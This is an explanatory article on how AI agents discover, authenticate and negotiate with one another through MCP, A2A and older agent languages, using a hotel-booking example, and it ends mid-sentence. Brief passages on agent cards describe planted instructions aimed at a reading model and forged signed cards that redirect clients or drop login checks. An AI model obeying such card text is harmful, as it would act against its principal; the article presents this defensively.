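# Handshake and negotiation protocols between AI agents: how agents that do not know each other coordinate

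## What a handshake between AI agents has to settle

In computer networking, a handshake is the short exchange of messages that two machines use to set up a connection before sending data. Software agents now use a similar exchange when they make contact, but they have more to settle, because the other agent often belongs to someone else and may have different goals.

An *agent* is software that pursues a task and acts without approval for each step. Today it usually has a large language model at its core. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle: the agent receives a goal as text, breaks it into subtasks, acts through software tools, observes the results and plans again. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes an agent, in which the language model determines the course of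 action, from an automated workflow, which runs through fixed steps.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. When two agents meet, the *initiator* opens the exchange and the *responder* answers. Each agent is the other's *counterpart*.

Varshney (2026), in *The Cost of Saying Hello*, defines the *handshake* as all communication from first contact until the initiator can send its first real task message with justified confidence that the counterpart can handle it. He divides it into discovery (locating the counterpart and fetching its description of itself), capability exchange, identity and session set-up, and any other signals the first task message requires. The work required depends on what counts as justified confidence. Varshney wanted to time the protocols, so he used a low standard. An initiator was ready once it had completed the protocol's set-up messages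 and seen that the counterpart listed an "echo" function, which returns its input unchanged. Neither side had to prove its identity. An agent that is about to spend someone's money needs much stronger grounds for confidence.

Suppose a traveller tells her agent to book a hotel room for one night for no more than $200. The agent finds a hotel whose bookings are handled by another agent. The traveller's agent is the initiator, the hotel's agent is the responder, and the traveller and the hotel are their respective principals. The hotel's agent does not know about the $200 limit, the traveller's agent does not know the lowest price the hotel would accept, and no human reads the messages before the agents answer them.

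### Why an agent differs from a web service

Software has booked hotel rooms for decades. A travel site's program sends the hotel's booking service a request with the dates and room type in fixed fields, and the service returns a price or an error. This works because people settled nearly everything beforehand, when a programmer read the documentation and the two companies signed a contract. Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, observe that many protocols specify only the order in which messages may be sent, and that they work fairly well in practice because the designers agree offline on what the messages mean and build those meanings into both programs. As a result, neither program can easily deal with a partner whose designers did not take part in that agreement.

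Agents in an open network have no central system to tell them in advance where the others are and how to reach them. Varshney contrasts them with the many small services inside one company's software, where a central system can provide this information. Wibowo and Polyzos make a related distinction between closed multi-agent systems, which run under one control plane, and open ones, in which agents from different developers collaborate.

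The hotel's agent also answers to the hotel. Chopra and Singh describe an agent as autonomous because it is its own domain of control, meaning that no other agent can make it act and it acts according to its principal's rationale. In their example of an online auction, if the auctioneer's software could control the bidders, it could make any of them bid any amount, and the result would no longer resemble an auction. This kind of autonomy has little to do with intelligence, so a simple script with a list of wanted items and maximum prices is as autonomous as a system that mines its owner's messages to work out what he would like to buy.

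Language models add a further difficulty because they will find a meaning in almost any text, whereas a booking service with fixed fields rejects whatever it cannot parse. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask whether the customer meant Illinois or Massachusetts. Existing agent protocols deliver the instruction and parse it correctly, but they have no built-in step for asking that question. Sander and colleagues also note that minor changes to a model's prompt can produce entirely different outputs, so two hotels that run the same model under slightly different instructions may treat the same request differently.

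Finally, the counterpart may change its mind. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, a seller offers a book at a price, the buyer accepts, and the seller then sends an updated offer. A protocol that lists only the permitted order of messages can allow this sequence without specifying whether the original offer bound the seller. If the buyer treats the offer as a commitment and the seller does not, the transaction can fail even though every message arrived intact. The word "quote" is also ambiguous. A merchant's price quote normally commits the merchant to sell at that price, while a stock quote only reports the last trade. When the hotel's agent writes "$180", the traveller's agent needs to know which kind of quote it is.

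### The questions and the uncertainty behind each

Before the traveller's agent can rely on the booking, it needs answers to six questions, each of which concerns a different kind of uncertainty.

| Question | Uncertainty about | In the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Can we exchange messages? | Capability | Where is the hotel's agent, which protocols does it support, and does it sell rooms at all? |
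| Who are you, and for whom do you act? | Identity | Does this agent act for the hotel? Did the traveller authorise the other one to book? |
| What will you do? | Meaning | Does "one night" include tax, and does it allow arrival after midnight? |
| On what terms? | Preferences | What is the lowest price the hotel would take, and the highest the traveller would pay? |
| Do we both know that we agreed? | Delivery | Did the last confirmation arrive, and does its sender know that it did? |
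| Will you keep to it? | Intent | Will the room still be free in the evening, and will the guest come? |

Yuan and colleagues cover part of this list. They examined 18 protocols to see whether agents can send and receive messages reliably, use a format both can interpret, and mean the same thing. They found increasingly mature support for transport and format, but little for clarification, for aligning context or for verifying that an action matches what the sender meant. Their framework concerns understanding, so it does not cover whether agents agree on terms such as price.

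The kinds of uncertainty also need different remedies. An agent can reduce its doubt about capability by reading a description or running a small test. Doubt about preferences is harder to reduce, because the counterpart often gains by concealing them. Once the hotel's agent learns of the $200 limit, it has little reason to ask for $170. Confirmations cannot fully remove doubt about delivery, because each one can also get lost, so the sender of the latest one cannot be sure it arrived. Intent is even harder to establish, since a dishonest agent can send the same messages as an honest one. The order in which agents settle these questions also matters, because a traveller's agent that bargains before checking identity may reveal its limit to an impostor.

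Many proposed answers rely on *digital signatures*. The signer's software generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign a message, it uses the private key to compute a value from the message, and sends that value, the signature, with it. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, and with a sound signature scheme nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key. If the hotel's agent signs an offer of a room at $180, the traveller's agent can later show a third party that the holder of that key signed exactly those words. The signature does not show that the key belongs to the hotel, that the hotel has a free room, or that it intends to hold one. An attacker can also copy a signed message and send it again, so protocols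 add numbers that are valid only once or must keep rising. Yuan and colleagues note that signatures can also protect the integrity of messages that pass through intermediaries, beyond the encryption of each separate hop.

### Shared plans and conflicting interests

Some of these questions are difficult only until the two agents communicate. Others remain difficult because one agent gains when the other loses. Game theory has a standard model for each case.

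In a pure coordination problem, the two agents have the same interests and only need to agree on a plan. For example, they may handle two message formats equally well but need to pick the same one. The initiator can solve this with a single message announcing the format it will use. The responder then does best by using that format too, and the initiator gains nothing by announcing one format and using the other.

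The *prisoner's dilemma* is the model for conflict. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other to a choice. Suppose the agents have already agreed on a room. The traveller's side cooperates if it gives up its other options, and defects if it keeps a second booking elsewhere and cancels one of the two at the last minute. The hotel's side cooperates if it keeps the room free, and defects if it sells the room twice in case the guest doesn't come. The numbers below are the payoffs for each side, with the traveller's first.

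| | Hotel cooperates | Hotel defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveller cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Traveller defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the hotel cooperates, the traveller's side gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the hotel defects, the traveller's side gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore better for the traveller's side in both cases, and the same is true for the hotel. Two agents that reason this way get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Talking does not help in a single meeting, because an agent that announces it will cooperate still does better by defecting, and its counterpart can work this out. The outcome changes only if something alters the payoffs or makes one side's action depend on the other's.

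Real bookings contain both problems. Agents that want to trade share an interest in a working channel, a common format and a common reading of the request. Negotiating the price falls somewhere between the two models. If the hotel would accept $150, both sides gain from any deal between $150 and $200, but they disagree about where in that range the price should be. Keeping the promise can come close to the prisoner's dilemma, at least between strangers who do not expect to meet again. A handshake that supplies only a shared plan therefore doesn't settle the price or give the agents a reason to keep their promises.

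### From fixed meanings to free text

Researchers worked on how agents exchange messages long before language models existed, starting with what the messages mean. They drew on the philosopher John Austin's idea that speaking is often a way of acting, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) applied this idea to software. It came out of a knowledge-sharing research programme funded by ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and early experiments with it began in 1990. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) describes KQML as the first attempt at a practical agent language of this kind.

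Every KQML message opens with a *performative*, a word that labels the sender's purpose. An agent sends "tell" to change what the receiver believes and "achieve" to change the receiver's goals. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) lists about two dozen reserved performatives. Developers could leave some out or add new ones, but they had to implement any reserved performative they used in the standard way. In one sample message, an agent requests the price of IBM shares. The message consists of the performative "ask-one", the query, the receiver's name, the language of the query and the *ontology*, the shared vocabulary that defines the terms in the query. Without a common ontology, the message could reach the right program and the program might still be unable to interpret "price".

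Chopra and Singh criticise KQML's assumption that an agent would "tell" only what it believed and that the receiver would add what it heard to its own beliefs. This is reasonable if one team builds all the agents and wants them to cooperate, but a buyer that followed this rule would believe whatever a seller claimed. Developers also had little guidance on which performative to choose, so many used "tell" for everything and encoded the actual meaning in the content in their own way.

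The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body founded in 1996, tried to do better with its Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL). FIPA (2002) published a library of 22 communicative acts, among them "request", "propose", "agree" and "cancel", and gave each a definition in formal logic. For agent *i* to "inform" agent *j* of a proposition φ, this condition must hold:

B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ)

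The sender, *i*, believes φ and does not believe that the receiver, *j*, already has a view on whether φ is true. The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe φ (B*ⱼ*φ). Whether it does depends on how far it trusts the sender, which is an improvement on KQML. FIPA also left agents free to ignore requests they received.

The definition still assumes a sincere sender. FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but placed such cases outside the specification. That excludes a hotel's agent that calls $190 its lowest price when it would accept $170. Chopra and Singh add that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes. If a merchant announces a delivery for Wednesday and nothing comes, the customer cannot tell an honest mistake from a lie without auditing the merchant's databases. Chopra and Singh also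 report that developers used FIPA's standard message sequences but never the formal definitions. KQML's "tell" and FIPA's "inform" serve the same purpose, but *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) notes that their formal meanings differ.

With language models, developers no longer all have to learn a shared vocabulary in advance. According to *G2CP* (2026), a proposal for a more structured message format, agents built on these models typically abandon structured protocols in favour of natural language. This makes them much more flexible. In the FIPA specification's example of a call for proposals, an agent requests a train journey from Frankfurt to Munich. The 10.45 express is a compatible reply, but a flight is not. A traveller's agent built on a language model can add that she would consider flying if the train takes too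 long, and a hotel's agent can interpret a request for a quiet room away from the lift without a field for either preference. But the meaning of a message now depends partly on the model that reads it, that model's instructions and whatever else it has just read.

Newer protocols such as A2A, which lets one agent pass tasks to another, and MCP, which connects models to tools and data, restore some structure by specifying how messages are formatted and sent. But Yuan and colleagues find that developers still rely largely on prompts and custom code, which each developer writes separately, to get agents to agree on meaning. The same applies to an agent's description of itself, which may go straight into the other agent's language model as text to interpret.

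## Finding the other agent and learning what it can do

Before the traveller's agent can ask for a room, it needs an address for the hotel's agent, a message format that both support and some evidence that the hotel's agent takes bookings. Three protocols provide these in different ways. Anthropic introduced MCP, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. It connects a *client*, usually an application built on a language model, to a *server*, which offers the tools or data. Google announced A2A (Agent2Agent) in April 2025. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) came from IBM's BeeAI project and merged into A2A in August 2025, but Varshney still included it in his measurements because some deployments remain.

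A hotel could use either MCP or A2A. With MCP, it would offer its booking system as a tool, and the traveller's agent would fill in the dates and room type itself. With A2A, the traveller's agent would describe what it wants, and the hotel's agent would work out how to provide it. Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the initiator does not see its tools, memory, model or plan. The hotel's agent might itself use MCP to reach the booking system.

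Neither protocol helps the traveller's agent choose a hotel. An MCP client must already have the server's address, and an A2A client must at least know the hotel's domain name. An A2A client can also look the agent up in a registry (a directory of agents), but A2A Protocol's *Agent discovery* says the community is still exploring a standard way to do this.

### MCP before and after July 2026

Until July 2026, every MCP connection began with the same fixed exchange, which Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) sets out:

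1. The client sends an `initialize` request with its own name, the protocol version it wants to use (normally the latest it supports) and the optional features it can handle. One such feature lets the server ask the user for missing information.
2. The server replies with the same version if it supports it, and otherwise with another version that it does support. It adds its own name and features, and sometimes a few lines of instructions for the language model that will use it. A client that does not support the server's version should disconnect.
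3. The client sends an `initialized` notice to show that it is ready.

The client then sends a `tools/list` request to get the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name and description, along with a *schema* that specifies the fields the tool accepts. If the hotel's list includes a tool for booking rooms, the client can call it.

The server could also open a session and give the client an identifier to attach to later messages. This caused problems for large services, which run many copies of a server behind a *load balancer*, a program that spreads requests among them. If a later message reached a different copy from the one that opened the session, that copy needed access to the stored session.

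The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and features, so any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the server does not support that version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client can try again with one of those. Servers must also answer a new request, `server/discover`, with their versions, features and identity. Clients may skip this request, so a client that already knows which tool it wants can call that tool in its first message.

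A hotel's server may still need to store the dates from one call to the next. It can create an identifier, such as a reservation number, and return it to the client, whose language model includes it in the next call. The maintainers found that this works better than a hidden session because the identifier is visible to the model. If the server needs the user to confirm a price halfway through a call, it returns a result labeled `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached.

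The old handshake will remain in use for some time. The official TypeScript library still uses it unless the developer selects another mode, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*. The Ruby library tries `server/discover` first and falls back to the old handshake if necessary, according to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* page for that library.

### Agent cards in A2A and ACP

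An A2A client starts by downloading a file. Each agent publishes an *agent card* at a fixed location on its domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, in which it describes itself, its skills and how to reach it. The card is written in JSON, a text format made up of labelled fields. The hotel's card could look like this, with the address shortened:

```json
{
  "name": "Harbour Hotel bookings",
  "description": "Answers questions about rooms and takes bookings.",
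  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "agent.harbourhotel.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "pushNotifications": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "book-room",
      "name": "Book a room",
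      "description": "Quotes a price for given dates and books the room.",
      "tags": ["hotel", "booking"]
    }
  ]
}
```

These are the fields that specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists as required. The first `version` is the hotel's software version, and `protocolVersion` is the version of A2A it uses. A *binding* is a way of encoding and sending A2A messages. A2A has three, which must all offer the same functions. An agent can list several interfaces in order of preference, and the client takes the first one it can use.

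The `capabilities` field affects how the agent must behave. Because the hotel has set `pushNotifications` to false, its agent must return an error if a client requests notifications. The `skills` field is much looser. Ghumare points out that other agents read it when deciding where to send work, and he compares the example requests that a skill can include to product copy. The hotel writes this text itself, and downloading the card does not test whether the agent can really book a room. A card can also carry a digital signature, and its text can contain instructions aimed at the language model that reads it. Later sections cover both.

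Once the client has found a suitable skill and interface, it can send its first task. It calls the `SendMessage` operation with its A2A version in a header and a text such as "Do you have a single room for the night of 14 November?"

ACP used a similar method. The client sent a `GET /agents` request, and the server returned a description of every agent it hosted. The client then picked one and started a task with `POST /runs`. As in A2A, the client needed only one round trip before sending the first task message.

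### What happens to a task in A2A

When the hotel's agent takes on the request, it creates a *task* with its own identifier, history and state. The two agents use the state to track the work's progress. The definitions below follow Google Cloud's *REST Resource* and, for the credentials request, the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents.

| State | Meaning | In the hotel booking |
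|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | The hotel's agent has received the request |
| Working | The agent is processing it | It is checking which rooms are free |
| Input required | Work has paused until more information arrives | It needs to know the arrival time |
| Authentication required | Work has paused until the client supplies credentials | It wants proof that the guest is entitled to a company rate |
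| Completed | The task finished successfully | It has sent a booking confirmation |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | The booking system crashed |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before completion | The traveller changed her plans |
| Rejected | The agent declined the task | The hotel does not take bookings for one night |

The last four states are final. A2A also has a value for tasks whose state is unknown.

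The two agents settle much of what remains while the task is in one of the first four states. If the hotel's agent offers a room at $180, it can set the task to "input required" and wait for an answer. But it would use the same state to ask about the arrival time, so the agents have to say in their messages that an offer is open and whether it binds the hotel. "Completed" means that the hotel's agent considers its work finished, but the room may still not be free when the guest arrives.

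### Governance and adoption

Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, with AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding organisations. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. In August 2026 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists it there as a "Growth Stage" project.

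The same announcement reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, but an organisation can express support without running an A2A agent. The announcement also says that A2A runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, without giving the number of agents, tasks or companies involved. Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft have built A2A into their platforms, so their customers can use it, but this does not show how many do. Ghumare adds that the specification has about 25,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, though a star only shows that someone bookmarked the project.

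MCP's maintainers report almost 500 million downloads a month across its main software libraries, and more than a billion downloads in total for both the TypeScript and the Python library. These figures come closer to measuring use, but one developer's automated tests can download the same library many times, and a downloaded library may never connect to a server outside the developer's company.

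The July announcement does contain one figure with a clear denominator. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, says that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month. That is evidence of real use at one company, by its own account, but querying a tool is quite different from negotiating with a stranger's agent. None of these figures measures how often agents negotiate with strangers' agents.

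Agents that use the same protocol may also run different versions of it. The JavaScript library for A2A reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, more than four months after the specification. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* advises developers to plan for such gaps, since the project's six language libraries catch up at different times.

### How long the opening exchange takes

Varshney ran his benchmark on a single computer on 10 August 2026. He used each protocol's official Python library to build a client and a small test agent, which offered only the echo function and did not require a login. He repeated each test 50 times and reported the median. To simulate a long-distance connection, he placed a relay between the client and the agent that delayed data by 25 milliseconds (ms) in each direction, or 50 ms for a round trip.

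In a *cold start*, the client had no information about the other agent. In a *warm reconnect*, it had connected to the agent before and could reuse whatever the protocol and library allowed it to store. In the third test, the client needed a translation function that the agent did not have, and Varshney measured how long the client took to discover this.

| Protocol | Cold start | Warm reconnect | Time to discover the missing function |
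|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, old handshake | 3 round trips, 230 ms | 3 round trips, 230 ms | 231 ms |
| MCP, July 2026 | 2 round trips, 122 ms | 1 round trip, 64 ms; or none, 7 ms | 117 ms |
| A2A | 1 round trip, 61 ms | none, 2 ms | 62 ms |
| ACP | 1 round trip, 62 ms | none, 7 ms | 58 ms |

The number of round trips explains most of these differences. Varshney treats gaps of less than about 5 ms as noise, so A2A and ACP were equally fast at a cold start. The amount of data mattered little. When he removed the artificial delay, all four handshakes took between 3 and 6 ms.

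The old MCP handshake took longer than expected for three round trips, partly because of the test itself. Two of the server's replies passed through the relay in two pieces, and the relay delayed each piece. However, the client also opened a new network connection for each of its three messages, and because of the relay, the test didn't capture the time this would take. Varshney estimates that these extra connections would add about 100 ms over a real link.

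The new version of MCP takes two round trips because the Python library sends `server/discover` and then `tools/list`. The first request is optional, so a client could send only `tools/list` and be ready after one round trip, as in A2A.

A difference of 170 ms is hardly noticeable for a single booking, but it adds up when an agent compares many counterparts, because ruling one out takes as long as getting ready to use it. At Varshney's rates, contacting 50 unsuitable hotels one after another would take about 11.5 seconds with the old MCP handshake and 3 seconds with A2A. The agent could save most of that time by contacting them in parallel. The difference also grows when counterparts are slow. When Varshney made the test agents wait two seconds before each reply, the old MCP handshake took six seconds, the new one four, and A2A and ACP two. None of the clients gave up or tried again.

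These times are all close to the minimum because the agents were anonymous. Logging in adds messages, which Varshney did not measure.

### The cost of reading a long list of skills

If a language model chooses the tool or the other agent, it has to read the descriptions, which take up part of its *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. Developers measure this amount in *tokens*, or fragments of words.

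With one function, each protocol's description took up fewer than 250 tokens. Varshney then estimated the size of longer lists by copying the entry for the echo function. Each copy added 24 tokens in A2A, 78 in MCP and 107 in ACP. A list of 200 came to 4,891 tokens in A2A, 15,618 in MCP and 21,405 in ACP. In a context window of 200,000 tokens, the A2A list would fill about 2%, the MCP list about 8% and the ACP list about 11% before the model had read anything about its task.

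A2A's lists are shorter than MCP's because an A2A entry has a name, a description and some tags, whereas an MCP entry also specifies exactly which fields the tool takes and returns. An agent that reads the hotel's A2A card learns that it can book a room there, but it may have to ask whether the hotel needs an arrival time. The agents could therefore end up using some of the tokens that A2A saves in the handshake on later questions and answers.

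Real lists would probably be longer than these estimates, since a booking tool needs more explanation than one that repeats its input. Varshney also counted the tokens without giving the lists to a model, so his figures don't measure how well a model chooses from 200 descriptions. Comparison shopping fills the context window quickly. At the same rates, ten hotels with 20 functions each would require about 15,800 tokens in MCP and 5,700 in A2A. Storing the lists saves the client from downloading them again, but a model that has never seen a hotel's list still has to read it.

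### When to check the version

Varshney also tested what happens when the other agent advertises a nonexistent protocol version. For MCP, he used a server that offered only version "2099-01-01". Both the old and the new client stopped within about 4 ms and reported that they did not support that version.

In a test of A2A, an altered card listed protocol version 99.0.0. The client downloaded the card, selected an interface and completed its echo tasks without a warning. This follows the A2A specification, which treats the version on the card as a description and leaves the check to the server. The client sends its own version with each task request, and the server must reject the request if it does not support that version. In the test, the server supported the client's version, 1.0, so the tasks succeeded.

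The test shows one advantage of checking late. The agent worked even though its card was wrong, so a client that insisted on a valid card would have rejected a usable agent. A stored card can also be out of date, because the hotel may have upgraded its software since the client saved it. During an upgrade, different copies of the hotel's server may run different versions. The reply to an actual request is better evidence of what the server supports at that moment.

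The disadvantage is that the client finds out about a real incompatibility only after it has sent its first task message. By then the traveller's agent may have dropped other hotels from its list and told this one when she is travelling. Varshney also warns that the error may look like a failure of the task. An agent could conclude that the hotel has no rooms when the two programs actually support different versions of A2A. One such incompatibility arose when version 1.0 changed the text for a task in progress from `working` to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. A program that recognises only the old text cannot tell what the new one means.

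A client can use both checks. It has already downloaded the card, so comparing the version number with its own takes no extra message. If they differ, it could download a fresh card or try another hotel first, and still rely on the server's reply for the final answer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now allows something similar. The server must check the version of every request, but a client can send `server/discover` to check in advance. If a request fails because of its version, the error lists the versions that would work, which gives the client a way to recover without human help.

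### Stored descriptions and answers for one caller

Reusing a stored description saves the most time when the same two agents meet often. Varshney calculated that over 100 contacts with the 50 ms delay, the old MCP handshake averaged 230 ms per contact and A2A averaged 2.6 ms. The new version of MCP averaged 64 ms with the library's normal settings and 7.8 ms if the client also stored which version the server used.

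The Model Context Protocol (MCP) figures depend on the server's caching settings. Varshney set his server to let clients keep its descriptions for an hour and share them with anyone. By default, the MCP library for Python labels every result as immediately out of date and not for sharing. A client that follows this label has to request the list of tools again each time, so a hotel that keeps the default will not get the fastest reconnects.

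A stored description can also go out of date. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to state how many milliseconds a client may treat a result as fresh, but describes this number as a hint. If the hotel sets it to one hour and removes a tool after ten minutes, a client may keep treating the tool as available for another 50 minutes. The server can offer to notify clients of changes. A client that receives a notice should discard its copy immediately. Without notices, the client may not detect the change until a call fails.

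For stored cards, A2A relies on the rules that web browsers use for storing pages. Under its discovery guidance, the server can attach a label to each version of a card, and the client can later send that label back and ask for the card only if it has changed. This still takes a round trip, but it avoids resending an unchanged card. The guidance contradicts Varshney's claim that a client has no efficient way to check whether a stored card is current, short of downloading it again.

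Some outdated information causes no visible error. The MCP guide for TypeScript gives the example of a client that has stored a record that a server supports only the old handshake. If the server has since upgraded but still accepts the old handshake, the connection succeeds and the client does not detect that it could use the new version. The guide therefore advises developers to record when they stored this information and to stop using it after a certain time.

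A public card is also limited because everyone receives the same one. If the hotel offers a discount to employees of one company and does not want other guests to know about it, it cannot put the offer on its public card. A server that answers each caller separately can include the offer for those employees alone, which used to be an argument for opening a session first.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) change list states that lists of tools no longer vary from one connection to another, but can still vary with the user's credentials. A server should label such a list as private so that programs do not share a stored copy between users. If the server mistakenly labels the employees' list as public, an intermediary may store it and give it to any other guest, revealing the discount even though the original request required a login.

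A2A handles this case with a second, *extended* agent card. The public card indicates that the extended card exists, and a client requests it with a separate operation, `GetExtendedAgentCard`. In both protocols, the hotel can tailor its answer to the caller without a long negotiation, but it first has to know who is calling.

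## Proving identity and authority

The caller and the server have equal reason to check each other. If an impostor answers for the Harbour Hotel, the traveller may pay for a room that the hotel has not reserved. If an impostor calls in her name, the hotel may hold a room for a guest who never comes.

"Identity" can refer to four different claims here, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

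| Claim | Usual evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This key controls this address | A certificate for the domain name | Whether the domain belongs to the business the traveller has in mind |
| This agent acts for this principal | A login token, or a delegation that the principal has signed | Whether the agent will use its authority as the principal wants |
| This software is what is running | A signed hash from the build system or the processor | Whether the software does its job well or honestly |
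| This agent behaves well | Test results and a record of past dealings | What it will do this time |

A fraudster could register a domain name that resembles the hotel's, obtain a valid certificate for it and run well-tested booking software there. Neither the certificate nor the software would prevent the traveller from losing her money.

### Addresses and signed agent cards

A2A leaves most of the work of proving identity and authority to ordinary web security. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encrypted connections in production and recommends that clients check the server's certificate. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that browsers and operating systems trust, issues this certificate to confirm that a public key belongs to a domain name. When the connection opens, the server proves that it holds the matching private key, which an attacker who diverts the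 traffic can't do. However, *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the certificate ties the key only to a domain name. It does not identify who built the agent, what code it runs or who authorised its use.

The hotel checks the traveller's agent by its credentials. The hotel's agent card lists the login methods it accepts, and the traveller's agent must obtain credentials outside A2A and attach them to every request. The hotel's server must check them each time, and then applies its own rules about what the caller may do. This works for a guest who already has an account, but A2A does not define how a stranger gets credentials that the hotel will accept.

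Version 1.0 of A2A added signed agent cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that a client downloads the card before it has any reason to trust the other side. Anyone who can alter or replace the card can direct the client to a different server, remove a login requirement or advertise skills that the agent lacks. Signing works as follows:

1. The hotel's software leaves out the `signatures` field, optional settings that the hotel never filled in and empty lists that A2A does not require. A setting that the hotel has explicitly switched off, such as `streaming` in its card, stays in. The software puts the rest into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces.
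2. It signs the result and adds the signature to the card, together with an identifier for the key and, optionally, the web address of a file that contains the public key.
3. The client puts the card it received into the same standard form, obtains the public key and checks the signature.

The card needs a standard form because a signature covers exact bytes. If the hotel's software drops an empty optional list and the client's software keeps it, the signature check fails even though nobody has tampered with the card.

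The client also needs an independent reason to trust the key. An attacker who replaces the whole card can sign the new one with his own key and include the address of his own key file, and the signature will be valid. The client could check the key against a stored list of keys from known providers, which the specification allows but does not require. It could instead require the key file to be on the hotel's own domain. The signature then adds little if the client downloads the card directly from the hotel, because the domain's certificate already protects the download. It adds more if the card comes from a registry, because the certificate only confirms that the client has reached the registry.

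Signing a card and checking its signature are both optional. The specification advises clients to verify at least one signature before trusting a card and prohibits the use of revoked keys, but its signing rules do not explain how a client learns that a key has been revoked. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A's software libraries include functions for both tasks, which makes signing easy but doesn't show how many developers do it. A valid signature confirms only who wrote the card, so the booking skill it lists may no longer work.

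### Certificates and decentralised identifiers

An organisation can also issue certificates to individual agents, usually in X.509, the format web servers use. Certificates can form a chain, in which a root authority signs the certificate of a lower authority, which then signs the agent's. A verifier needs only the root's public key in advance. If someone steals an agent's private key, the issuer adds the certificate to a revocation list, which verifiers must check to learn that it has been revoked.

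A *decentralised identifier* (DID) is an identifier that its owner can create without asking a central issuer. Looking it up produces a document with the owner's public keys. Depending on the type of DID, this document may be stored on a website or a blockchain, for example, or derived from the identifier itself. The owner proves control by signing a message with the matching private key. This shows the hotel that the same key holder has returned, but not who that is. To establish that, the owner can present a *verifiable credential*, a statement about the owner that someone else has signed. A tourist board could sign one to confirm that a DID belongs to a licensed hotel.

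| | Central registry | Decentralised identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The registry can withdraw an agent's certificate in one place | The owner replaces the key, if the type of DID allows it, and each issuer withdraws its own credentials |
| Impersonation | The registry can refuse a false "Harbour Hotel", if it checks applicants properly | Nobody can use the hotel's DID without its key, but anyone can create another DID and call it "Harbour Hotel" |
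| Privacy | The registry may see who looks up whom, and counterparts can link an agent's dealings through its certificate | An agent can use a new DID for each counterpart, but a credential that it shows to several of them may link them again |
| Who must be trusted | The registry's operators and whoever guards its root key | The issuers of credentials and the system that stores the DID documents |

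A registry has a clear advantage after a key is stolen, provided that verifiers check it often. If the hotel downloads the revocation list once a day, the thief may have almost a day to use the key. With a DID, the thief may be able to replace the keys and lock out the owner, who has no central authority to appeal to.

Decentralised designs offer more privacy, but some of their techniques also work with ordinary certificates. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) proposes agent cards with *selective disclosure*. The issuer signs hashes of the card's fields. (A *hash* is a short value computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different one.) The agent then reveals only the fields that a particular counterpart needs. The hotel could use one signed card and reveal its employee discount only to agents from the company concerned.

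Agents that do not know each other need a third party, whichever identity system they use. A traveller's agent contacting the Harbour Hotel for the first time can rely on a registry or on a credential from the tourist board, but it must already recognise the registry or the board. If the two agents have met before, a decentralised identifier (DID) is enough for each to recognise the other's key.

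### Verifying a two-link delegation chain

The traveller could authorise her agent by giving it a login token, but many tokens work for anyone who holds them. The A2A specification warns that if agents pass credentials from one to the next, each agent may see them. A *delegation chain* is a series of signed statements that pass authority from a principal to an agent. Each statement names the key of the agent that may use it, so an agent without that key can't use the statement even if it sees it.

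Suppose the traveller's assistant gives the hotel booking to a second agent, which runs only for this task. The hotel knows the traveller's public key from her loyalty account. The chain has two links:

| | Link 1 | Link 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The traveller | The assistant |
| Subject | The assistant's key | The booking agent's key |
| Scope | Check availability, book one room for the night of 14 November, and delegate these rights once | Book one room for the night of 14 November |
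| Valid | 1 to 14 November | 10 November, 9:00 to 10:00 |

The chain omits the $200 limit because the hotel's agent reads the chain and should not learn the limit. Her own agents have to obey the limit, or a payment service has to enforce it.

At 9:20 on 10 November, the booking agent presents both links and asks for a room. The hotel's agent makes five checks:

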